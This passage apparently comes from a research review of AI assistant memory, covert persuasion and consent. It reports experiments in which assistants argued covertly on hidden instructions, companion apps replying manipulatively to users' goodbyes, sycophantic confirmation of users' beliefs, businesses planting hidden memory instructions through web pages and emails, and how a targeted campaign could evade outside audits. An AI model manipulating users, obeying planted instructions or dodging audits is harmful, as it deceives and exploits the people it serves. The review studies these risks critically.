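Every group used the same familiar assistant and had the handoff documents available, so the experiment can't show whether familiarity or stored information made the covert arguments more persuasive. Testing this would have required another group whose assistant argued covertly but was new to them and had no handoff document. People who trusted the assistant before the arguments began moved more than those who didn't (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but chance could easily explain the difference, and the largest effect came from a chatbot that participants had never used before.

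The hidden instruction also made almost no use of the personal knowledge that makes memory worrying. The researchers used each participant's earlier opinion to decide which side the assistant should argue, but they didn't tell it to look for the participant's fears or weaknesses. If Anna's assistant were trying to persuade her to support a basic income, it could bring up the policy on a night when she was worrying about rent and describe what $1,500 a month would do for her. The experiment didn't test this kind of approach.

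Other features of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual. Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect on abortion or immigration, where many people have firm views. They also paid participants to keep talking to the assistant. On the other hand, a determined company could train a model to be persuasive instead of relying on one extra instruction, and could let it argue at greater length. Participants also knew they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on their guard. The sample was more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in those states as a whole, and engaged people tend to be harder to persuade.

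### The cost of being noticed

People in the covert group were somewhat more likely to feel that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it and to keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations each. Measured in standard deviations, the hidden instruction changed their opinion of the assistant more than three times as much as their opinion of basic income.

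Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, and that a company wanting a larger effect would have to argue more often or more forcefully, which users would notice more easily. They mention an episode in May 2025 that people noticed at once, when xAI's chatbot Grok brought up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics.

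The evidence that covert persuasion made people rate the assistant lower is weaker than the evidence that the persuasion had little effect. The covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. When the researchers combined all the ratings of the assistant into one score, the difference narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Payment may have kept some dissatisfied people from leaving, but people who had not been warned about persuasion might have noticed less. A user who senses some bias may not know which belief the assistant is promoting.

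### How often people bring up politics

Openings for most political subjects were even rarer than for basic income. On the researchers' platform, the war in Iran came up in 0.7% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%.

Data from other assistants show a similar pattern, although the figures depend on what counts as politics. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, put politics at about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used a much broader definition that included help with government forms, and found political content in 3.9%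 of 4.3 million publicly released chatbot conversations. Most users in the political conversations wanted information or help with a text, and few stated an opinion.

According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. At the 0.51% rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks.

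These averages don't show how sharply election questions peaked. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as those for judges, than in prominent ones. The eight-week experiment ended in September, before this peak. An assistant with a political aim might therefore have its best opportunity in the last days before a vote, when people ask about unfamiliar candidates and any effect has less time to fade.

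### When the user asks for advice

Someone shopping for a savings account or headphones raises the subject herself, so the assistant needs no pretext. It can discuss the options at length, and it gives its answer just before she decides. In the two-step model, the share of people reached is close to 100% among those who ask. The sponsored-book experiment worked this way, and its persuasive chatbot more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

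*Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) collected shopping requests that people had described on Reddit forums about ChatGPT and AI, and found that most sought help with a decision, such as matching products to a budget or choosing a scent. People who post on such forums are probably keener on AI than most customers, so the sample doesn't show how common these requests are. But even if someone asks for advice on only one large purchase a year, a seller may care about that conversation more than any other.

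The small effect on views about basic income is therefore poor evidence that an assistant couldn't steer purchases. An assistant might still fail to steer them, because people may check a bank's terms more carefully than the description of a free book, and a customer who regrets a purchase has a reason to distrust the next recommendation.

Personal advice also gives an assistant a chance to persuade the user, often when the user is upset. The pilot study on social media came closest to testing this, but the model had instructions to stop arguing if a participant showed any distress. That was the right precaution, and it means the results don't apply to people in distress.

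### Audits from outside

Covert persuasion has to appear in the text an assistant writes. Velez and colleagues argue that independent auditors could therefore detect it by regularly sending an assistant the same questions and checking whether the answers become more political. A general attempt to move users to the left or right would be easier to find than a campaign on one issue, because it would alter answers on many subjects.

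Researchers already run audits on this scale. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) reports how 12 models answered more than 12,000 questions, asked almost daily from July to November 2024. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) describes automated tests that keep the user's location, browser and settings constant, so that any change in the answers is more likely to come from the chatbot. Auditors can also focus on questions that are likely to give the assistant a chance to persuade. An assistant that mentions basic income in 3.4% of all conversations will mention it much more often when every question is about jobs or taxes.

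Such audits work best when an assistant treats all users the same way. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant argued against a basic income with users who supported it and for one with users who opposed it. An auditor using a new account would have no recorded opinion for the assistant to argue against, so a company that targeted only users with a known view could pass the audit.

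Auditors could instead create test accounts with different histories, but the answers may differ for innocent reasons. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT with invented users whose Republican or Democratic views were stored through its memory feature or custom instructions. The suggestions mostly overlapped, but the wording and the reasons differed. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models the same questions about the midterms, gave them the same search results, and changed only the stored notes about the user. A note that the user preferred a particular publisher made the models 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to cite it among their first three sources. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points.

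Nobody had told these models to favour a side, so an auditor who finds that two accounts get different answers still has to work out whether ordinary personalisation or a hidden instruction caused the difference. Hagar could isolate the effect of the notes because the test system was open and recorded everything the model received. Outsiders rarely get that much access to the memory systems of commercial assistants. To audit shopping advice, investigators would also need to know which sellers pay the company, since a biased recommendation can look like a good match for the customer's stored preferences.

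## What records and reports from deployed assistants show

In most of the experiments, researchers chose the assistant and gave people a reason to talk to it. Records from products in everyday use show what assistants store and write in conversations that researchers did not arrange. These records can show how often something happens but rarely why, because users were not randomly assigned to different versions of the product. Lawsuits and other case reports describe individuals in detail and can show that a harm is possible, but not how common it is.

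### What ChatGPT stored about its users

Companies don't publish their users' memories, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Dash and colleagues studied the histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe or the United States, who had requested the files and donated them to research. The files recorded each time ChatGPT saved a note, and the researchers could trace the note to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

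To find out whether users had asked for each note, the researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". Only 84 of the notes followed such a request, so the researchers counted the other 96% as unprompted. In conversations that produced any notes, ChatGPT saved about one for every 11 messages.

GPT-4o then labelled what the notes contained. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them. In 7% it found data that has special protection under the regulation, most often about health. More than half of the participants had at least one note with specially protected data, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked. These figures don't show whether storing the data was lawful. The labels are also rough, since GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels only 74% of the time in a check of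 100 notes.

The study's best-known figure is that 52% of the notes contained psychological information, though most of these notes are less intimate than that sounds. Of the psychological notes, 73% contained "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, while 14% contained emotions and 11% beliefs. In October 2026, a post on X claimed that ChatGPT was secretly writing a psychological profile of every user. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reproduced the post but pointed out that the percentages describe notes, not users.

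Some notes nonetheless recorded vulnerabilities that a manipulator could exploit. One described a fear of failure in major career decisions, and another recorded that the user felt lonely despite having friends and family. A third described the user as relying heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. That note would be more useful to someone selling a dubious health product than the user's age and personality score.

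Most notes reflected what people had said, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the notes as directly grounded in what users said, but their figure is based on the share of a note's words that also appear in the user's messages or earlier notes. Common words will often match by accident, and a mistake copied from an old note would count as grounded. When they compared each note only with the message that prompted it, the figure was 47%.

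A better test used GPT-4o to check whether each note followed from the user's history. GPT-4o classified 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. Some of the 9% came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access. Others were guesses, such as "User likes Nirvana" after a user asked for bands like Nirvana. A wrong guess about music does little harm, but an assistant could make the same mistake with a question about a friend's debts and record that the user is in debt.

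Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* analysed a larger and more international collection of 12,112 notes from 766 users. Only 0.6% of the notes showed any sign that the user had asked for them. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. But more than a quarter of the users had notes that identified other people, such as their children, former partners or colleagues, who had never agreed to be included. Two notes contained working credentials that users had pasted in to get help.

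Garimella also looked at 577 users who had at least three notes each. For 78 of them (13.5%), the notes recorded that the user had acted on ChatGPT's recommendations about investments, budgets or debts, a sign that they relied on it for financial advice. The argument about influence depends on an assistant keeping a record of what has worked on someone, and some of ChatGPT's notes apparently contained part of such a record, though they were not designed for that purpose. GPT-5 did the labelling in a few hours, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that needs checking, so the percentages are best treated as estimates.

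Both analyses cover the separate notes that ChatGPT saved during a chat. In June 2026, OpenAI began to roll out a different system, first to paying customers in the United States. It relies on a running summary that a background process writes. Until then, this summary had only supplemented the saved notes. Users can read the highlights on a summary page. According to The Decoder, the page sorts the summary into categories such as work and hobbies, and users can correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again.

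The figures of 96% and 52% therefore describe an older ChatGPT. Under the new system, users probably initiate an even smaller share of what it remembers, because a background process runs without requests. But the summary page may make the memories easier to find. In *AI Never Forgets*, a study of users' views of the feature, most participants were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them, and they wanted to see and control more of it.

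### Outsiders who try to add memories

A note can also come from someone other than the user or the company that runs the assistant. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to plant entries in the memories of users' assistants. Their web pages and emails offered an AI summary, and anyone who accepted also passed their assistant a hidden instruction to remember the business as a trusted source or to recommend it ahead of others.

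Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different instructions of this kind in email traffic. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. Every case involved a real business, not a criminal group. Ready-made tools made the technique easy to use.

These figures count only attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people followed the links, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether anyone bought something as a result. The attempts worked better on some assistants than on others, and several that people had reported earlier no longer worked when Microsoft tried them. Microsoft sells security software, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such threats.

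If an instruction did get through, it could change the assistant's later advice, since a stored note about a preferred publisher strongly affected which sources the models cited in Hagar's test. The user, who agreed only to a summary, would not have consented to this lasting change. The finding also means that more people have a motive to exploit memory, since a seller may be able to do so without controlling the assistant or paying its owner.

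### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how such apps respond when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23% of the conversations in three collections of real chats. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. This means an app can often tell when a user is about to leave.

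The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. On PolyBuzz and Talkie, nearly 60% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something she would miss. The rates were 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no such replies. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. The apps' replies were real, but GPT-4o produced what the abstract calls "real farewells".

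This is good evidence of propensity, at least on the apps as they were in 2025, but it doesn't explain the behaviour. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras, which fits the idea that a financial motive matters. But Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the other five apps. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether developers had asked for such replies or the models had learned to produce them in training.

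One experiment measured the effects of six replies to a user's goodbye. In it, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye, and Jessie gave one of the six replies at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies, and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was slightly cooler in tone in this second experiment.

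| Jessie's reply | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Inclination to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

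The paper reports that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times, but that figure counts messages, and the number of messages after a neutral goodbye was close to zero. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 seconds longer. The hint made people curious, and the other replies made some of them angry enough to answer back, but enjoyment was not why they stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

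An eighty-second delay matters little on one evening, but it could add up for someone who says goodbye every night. More troubling, the hint kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. These results suggest that customers punish clinginess and threats but may put up with a tactic that feels friendly, which would weaken companies' argument that customers would abandon a manipulative product.

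None of this depended on memory. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations in the app tests, and Jessie gave everyone the same replies. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one. A companion evidently doesn't need a long history with users to keep them from leaving right away. But a ten-minute difference can't show what months of shared history would add, especially if the companion could hint at news about something the user had confided.

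### Patterns in 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to search for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a general-purpose assistant, from a week in December 2025. The team included Anthropic researchers. In the paper, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

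A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, decides for the user which partner in a quarrel is the bad person, or writes every message the user sends to someone they are dating. This measure covers more than manipulation, because users often asked for what they got. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, the usual cause was sycophancy. Claude agreed with a suspicion or a grand idea, and the user then built on that agreement.

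One model filtered out conversations that appeared irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest on each measure as none, mild, moderate or severe. Models then grouped and summarised the results to protect users' privacy.

| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
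| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, in conversations about software | under 1% |

People who had acted against their values often told Claude they regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote that "it wasn't me". Most people who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret. Sharma and colleagues consider both rates of expressed regret a lower bound, because many others with regrets presumably never mentioned them to Claude.

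All the rates are per conversation, which makes them hard to translate into a risk per person. Suppose each user has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year. If conversations with a severe potential to distort beliefs were spread evenly, about a third of users would have at least one in a year. If they were concentrated among a few people in crisis, far fewer users would be affected, but each of them many times. The study examined each conversation in isolation, so its results are consistent with either possibility.

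The reported decimals also overstate how precise the ratings are. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement. The study is better evidence of where problems occur than of how often they occur. Conversations about personal life carry far more risk than those about software, and personal details are also what make a stored record sensitive.

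In some conversations, users showed signs of dependence in the everyday sense, such as asking Claude whether to shower or eat first, or worrying about message limits or losing a conversation. Among conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed. A transcript can't show whether Claude had made things worse for them or was the only help they had left. The four-week trials measured changes in dependence more directly, but most of their participants were not in crisis.

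Some users who treated Claude as a romantic partner wrote "memory files" with its name, anniversaries and their shared history, so that the relationship could continue from one chat to the next. Their attachment probably led them to create these memories. So if a company found that its most attached users also had the fullest saved memories, it could not conclude that memory had caused the attachment. Sharma and colleagues did not compare users with and without memory.

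They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users approved less often when they showed signs of regretting something they had done, but more often when they had adopted a distorted belief. A company that trained its models directly on such ratings would therefore reward some of the behaviour it wants to avoid, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

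Developers don't have to pass this pressure on to their models. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a preference model, which scores possible answers. When the researchers used one to choose among Claude's answers to 360 difficult prompts, the share of disempowering answers neither rose nor fell much.

The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and the kinds of people who left ratings may also have changed.

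### Lawsuits over dependence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT worked its way into his life over several months and then encouraged and helped him to plan his death, according to a summary by Tech Justice Law (2025), an organisation that brings such cases. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT drew him away from people who could have supported him (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The legal claims in the *First Amended Complaint* include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

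Memory is part of the alleged defect. According to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the complaint alleges that OpenAI launched GPT-4o with features intended to foster psychological dependency, including a warm, human-like manner and a persistent memory that collected personal details. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* also names memory as a theme of the organisation's public messaging about the case. The organisation advised the family's lawyers, so it is not an independent source. Because the complaint combines memory with several other features, even a verdict for the family might not establish that memory contributed to his death.

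According to the amended complaint, as reported by Dataconomy, Adam's use of ChatGPT rose from dozens of chats a day in January, when 1.6% contained self-harm content, to 300 a day in April, when 17% did. The family links the rise to a change in OpenAI's safety rules that February. The figures would also fit if Adam's distress was growing for other reasons and he turned to ChatGPT more as it grew. Both explanations could be true, and the figures alone are not enough to tell them apart.

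OpenAI first expressed sympathy to the family and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. The company said its top priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse" (Fortune, 2025). It later added parental controls and alerts for signs that a teenager might be distressed. These changes show that OpenAI saw room for improvement, but they are not an admission that its product caused the death.

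No court has confirmed the family's account. As of February 2026, the law-firm article *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death* described the case as active, with no final finding on liability. A later court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), concerns a petition to coordinate related lawsuits in California, including Raine. Coordination means managing similar cases together and doesn't decide whether their claims are true.

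In an earlier case against the companion app Character.AI, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the claims could then succeed.

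*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more lawsuits from one week in October 2026, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. That same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three private suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The number of cases shows how seriously officials and families take the issue, but it is a poor guide to how often harm occurs. The eight states coordinated their suits and used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, so they are not independent accounts.

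A complaint also presents only the messages that one side selected, from what may be thousands. If Raine or a similar case reaches trial, the court could examine evidence that outside researchers rarely see, including which stored details ChatGPT had in its context when it wrote a particular reply. That evidence would be a much better test of whether memory played a part.

### When a familiar companion changes

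Users can also suffer when a company alters an assistant they have grown attached to. De Freitas and colleagues report that users reacted with something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Their reaction is strong evidence of attachment but weaker evidence of dependence.

It is even weaker evidence about memory, which Replika lacked in 2023. A change in the companion's behaviour upset users. A company can make such a change overnight without deleting any of its records about users, and keeping those records would not necessarily preserve what users valued in the relationship.

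## What users agree to and what the law requires

Someone who turns on an assistant's memory has agreed to let it store information about her. She may not have agreed to let anyone use that information to influence her. That depends on what the company told her, what she asked for and whether she can change her mind.

### Two users and four conditions

Daniel turns on memory so his assistant will remember which recipes he liked. Four months later he mentions that his mother has died and that Sundays are hard, because they used to cook lunch together. In the spring he asks for a chicken recipe. The assistant gives him one and adds, "Sundays have been lonely since you lost your mum. A meal-kit subscription would give you something to look forward to." The subscription costs $60 a month, and the company that owns the assistant earns a commission.

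Maya tells her assistant that she wants to run three times a week. "If I try to get out of it," she writes, "push me, and remind me why I started." One wet Tuesday, she says she will skip her run. The assistant reminds her that she started running to keep up with her children, and that she regretted skipping her last two runs.

Both assistants use something personal to change a person's behavior. Under the definition used so far, consent to this must be informed, specific, voluntary and revocable.

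Daniel was told that the assistant would store facts about food. He may not have realised that it would keep a remark about his mother, or that a seller could profit from that remark. A label on the offer would tell him about the commission but might not weaken the pitch much, since labels made no clear difference to people's choices in the sponsored-book experiment. Maya knows that the assistant will push her and why, even though she can't predict its exact words.

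Daniel's agreement is weakest on specificity. He agreed to let the company use his data for cooking, and he mentioned his mother's death hoping for some sympathy. The company could argue that meal kits are close enough to recipes, and a plain recommendation for one might well fall within what he wanted, but nothing he agreed to covers using his grief to sell it. Maya's request names both a goal and a means of reaching it, but it also has limits. If the assistant tried to frighten her by bringing up her father's heart attack, she could fairly object that she had asked for encouragement, even though the goal was hers.

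Nobody forced Daniel to turn on memory, so his choice was voluntary in one sense. It would be less voluntary if the company offered memory only to people who also accepted personalised selling. Maya thought of the arrangement herself. The company that owns her assistant gains nothing when she goes for a run, although that would change if it sold running shoes.

Daniel can revoke his permission by switching memory off, but he first has to notice how the assistant is using what it remembers, and by then he may have bought the subscription. When Maya says "I don't feel like it today", it sounds like a withdrawal of consent, but she asked the assistant to overrule her when she says this.

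### Agreeing to influence in advance

One objection is that nobody can consent to this kind of influence beforehand. Daniel's mother was alive when he turned on memory, and he couldn't have known what he would later confide, what a model would infer from it or which sellers would want to use it. If consent requires some idea of what one is agreeing to, no wording could have made his agreement valid. The objection seems to apply to Maya too, because an argument she could predict word for word probably wouldn't persuade her to leave the house.

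But people often authorise things they can't foresee in detail. A patient agrees to an operation without knowing which complications the surgeon will meet, and a runner hires a coach partly to hear things she hasn't thought of. They need to know the aim, the kinds of means and the limits, and a standing instruction can set these out. Maya's instruction already gives the aim and the means, and she could set limits by adding that the assistant must never comment on her weight or push her when she is ill.

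This reply works for Maya because she can compare each message with her own instruction. It would not work for Daniel if he had ticked a box letting the company "use anything you share to make our offers more persuasive". The box would be honest, but the aim would be the company's and the permission would have no limits, so he still couldn't tell what he was agreeing to.

The user must also be able to cancel a standing instruction. Philosophers call an agreement that binds one's later self a *Ulysses contract*, after the hero who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. Maya's instruction would not count as consent if she could never cancel it, but it would be useless if any grumble cancelled it. She could choose a phrase in advance, such as "stop pushing me", that always ends the arrangement. The assistant could also ask her every month or so whether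 she still wants it. Her answer would be more reliable on a calm evening than during an argument about running, though months of encouragement may have changed what she wants.

The assistant must then follow the instruction. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) describes repeatedly telling ChatGPT to ask reflective questions one at a time. The preference appeared among the saved memories, but ChatGPT did not reliably follow it. This is one person's experience with a 2025 product, but an assistant that doesn't keep to one question at a time might also keep pushing a user who has told it to stop.

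Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, tested standing rules for storage. Their system, FENCE, lets users choose types of information they don't want an assistant to remember. The assistant can still use that information during the conversation in which it comes up, but FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory unless the user makes an exception. With a rule against storing emotionally difficult experiences, Daniel could have talked about his mother without adding her death to his file.

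Fifteen people tried both FENCE and the usual method of deleting memories after they are stored. They said FENCE was easier to use and more trustworthy, and that they better understood what the system would remember. All of them had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they were probably more receptive than most users. FENCE controls only what an assistant remembers. Applying similar rules to an assistant's influence on users would require detecting sales pitches or appeals to grief in its own replies, which is harder.

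### What users know about memory

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought an assistant remembers things only within a single conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data, and one worried about this. A third group, often people with some technical knowledge, thought the system summarises conversations or picks out important points, which is close to how memory works. Many admitted they didn't know how it worked. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory at all, and an AI researcher had never used the feature.

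These mistakes affect consent in different ways. A user who thinks memory ends with the conversation has no reason to check what the assistant has stored. A user who thinks her conversations go into the model may worry about strangers seeing her secrets and overlook the more ordinary possibility that the assistant will use them in later conversations with her. The first belief is partly right, since it is true of early chatbots and of any assistant with its memory turned off.

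Participants still mentioned profiling and unwanted persuasion among memory's drawbacks, and some withheld or disguised details to protect themselves. They wanted assistants to ask for consent when creating a memory and to let them restrict what it could be used for. People can evidently foresee that a record might be used to persuade them, even if they don't know how the record works.

Xu and colleagues surveyed 146 American users about times they had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. Participants described 179 such incidents, which the researchers sorted into 15 categories. No new category appeared among the last 50 participants, so the list probably covers most of what similar users want an assistant to forget. The list includes emotionally vulnerable experiences as well as information that laws and company policies usually treat as sensitive. A company could therefore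 follow a standard list of sensitive topics and still store things that many users would want left out.

The survey can't show how common such regrets are, because the researchers recruited only people who had them. The interviews covered a small group of young, mostly well-educated people. Neither study is enough to estimate what share of all users misunderstand memory, though the interviews suggest that misunderstandings are easy to find even among people who know a lot about technology.

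Companies tend to describe memory as something users manage. The phrase "You're in control" appeared five times in OpenAI's documentation about memory, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). Yet ChatGPT had created nearly all the notes in Dash and colleagues' study without being asked.

### Settings and advertising in four products

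Daniel turned memory on himself, which makes his case unusually favourable to the company. Where memory is on by default, users may never make that choice. BGR reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory was on by default everywhere except the EU and some other European countries. OpenAI's current help page does not give the default.

The table compares the four main consumer assistants. The entries for ChatGPT come from OpenAI's help pages on memory and advertising. The entries for Gemini come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the questions and answers published with it. The entries for Claude and Meta AI rely partly on older announcements by Anthropic and Meta.

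| Assistant | Removing a memory | Use of conversations or memories for advertising | Date of advertising statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Delete the saved memory and every source that contains the information | Yes, on the Free and Go plans, if the user's advertising settings allow it | October 2026 |
| Gemini | Edit or delete the entry in the memory summary, and delete the chat it came from | No | October 2026 |
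| Claude | Delete it in the memory settings | No, because Claude carries no advertising | February 2026 |
| Meta AI | Delete it from the list of saved memories | Yes, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea | October 2025 |

Removing a memory can take several steps. To make ChatGPT forget his mother's death, Daniel would have to delete the saved memory and the chat in which he mentioned it, and correct the memory summary. He would also have to check his uploaded files and any connected apps, such as a Gmail account with messages about the funeral. He could use the summary page to stop ChatGPT from mentioning her death, but that would not delete the source. This could spare him painful reminders, but also make it harder to notice that ChatGPT still has the information.

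Google gave Gemini a similar page. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) described it in November as a snapshot of what the assistant remembers. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers. Google deletes chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. If human reviewers have read a chat, however, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original.

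All these controls depend on deletion working. CJR reports that when Miranda Bogen tested assistants in July 2025, they sometimes deleted memories on request and sometimes brought them up again later. Joshi found that ChatGPT's answer about what it knew did not fully match its list of saved memories. Both tests are more than a year old and the products have since changed, but OpenAI still warns that neither the summary nor the list of sources under an answer is complete.

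ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also offer temporary or incognito chats that stay out of memory. Xu and colleagues point out that users have to choose this mode before they start. Daniel began by asking about dinner and had no reason to expect he would end up talking about his mother.

OpenAI has one setting for personalised advertisements and another for using past chats and memory to choose them. Advertisers do not see the conversations or memories. If users turn personalisation off, ChatGPT still shows advertisements based on the current conversation. They can avoid all advertisements by paying for a higher plan or by accepting lower limits on the free one.

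OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Meta's announcement similarly excluded conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Neither list includes bereavement, though grief might count as a mental health topic. OpenAI's rule also concerns where an advertisement appears, and the help page does not rule out using a memory of a painful conversation to choose an advertisement for a later conversation about chicken recipes.

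The sales pitch Daniel received was part of the assistant's answer. If OpenAI keeps its promise that advertising will not influence answers, ChatGPT could show him a labelled advertisement for meal kits but could not write the sentence about his mother on a seller's behalf. But the promise covers advertising, and does not clearly stop OpenAI from using the same technique to promote its own paid plan.

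Google's position may be about to change. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that a Google DeepMind job listing pointed to plans for advertising in Gemini based on users' conversations. A job listing is not a policy, and Google has promised to tell users clearly if it starts using their Gemini chats for advertising. Google already follows different rules in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes an October change to Google's privacy policy that lets information from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts shape the advertisements in AI Mode. Someone who knows Gemini's rule could easily assume that it applies to AI Mode too.

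### EU data protection law

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. Possible bases include the user's consent, the company's need for the data to carry out a contract with the user, and a *legitimate interest* that the user's rights do not outweigh. If a company relies on consent, the user must give it freely, for a specific purpose, with adequate information and through a clear action. Withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

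Companies do not always use consent as their legal basis for remembering users. Google lists consent as its basis for Gemini's Memory feature in the EU and the UK, but also cites legitimate interests for using past conversations to make answers more relevant. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, lists contract and legitimate interests as the bases for personalising its services in general, and does not list memory separately. A company can therefore comply with the GDPR without the user having consented to memory in the fuller sense used here.

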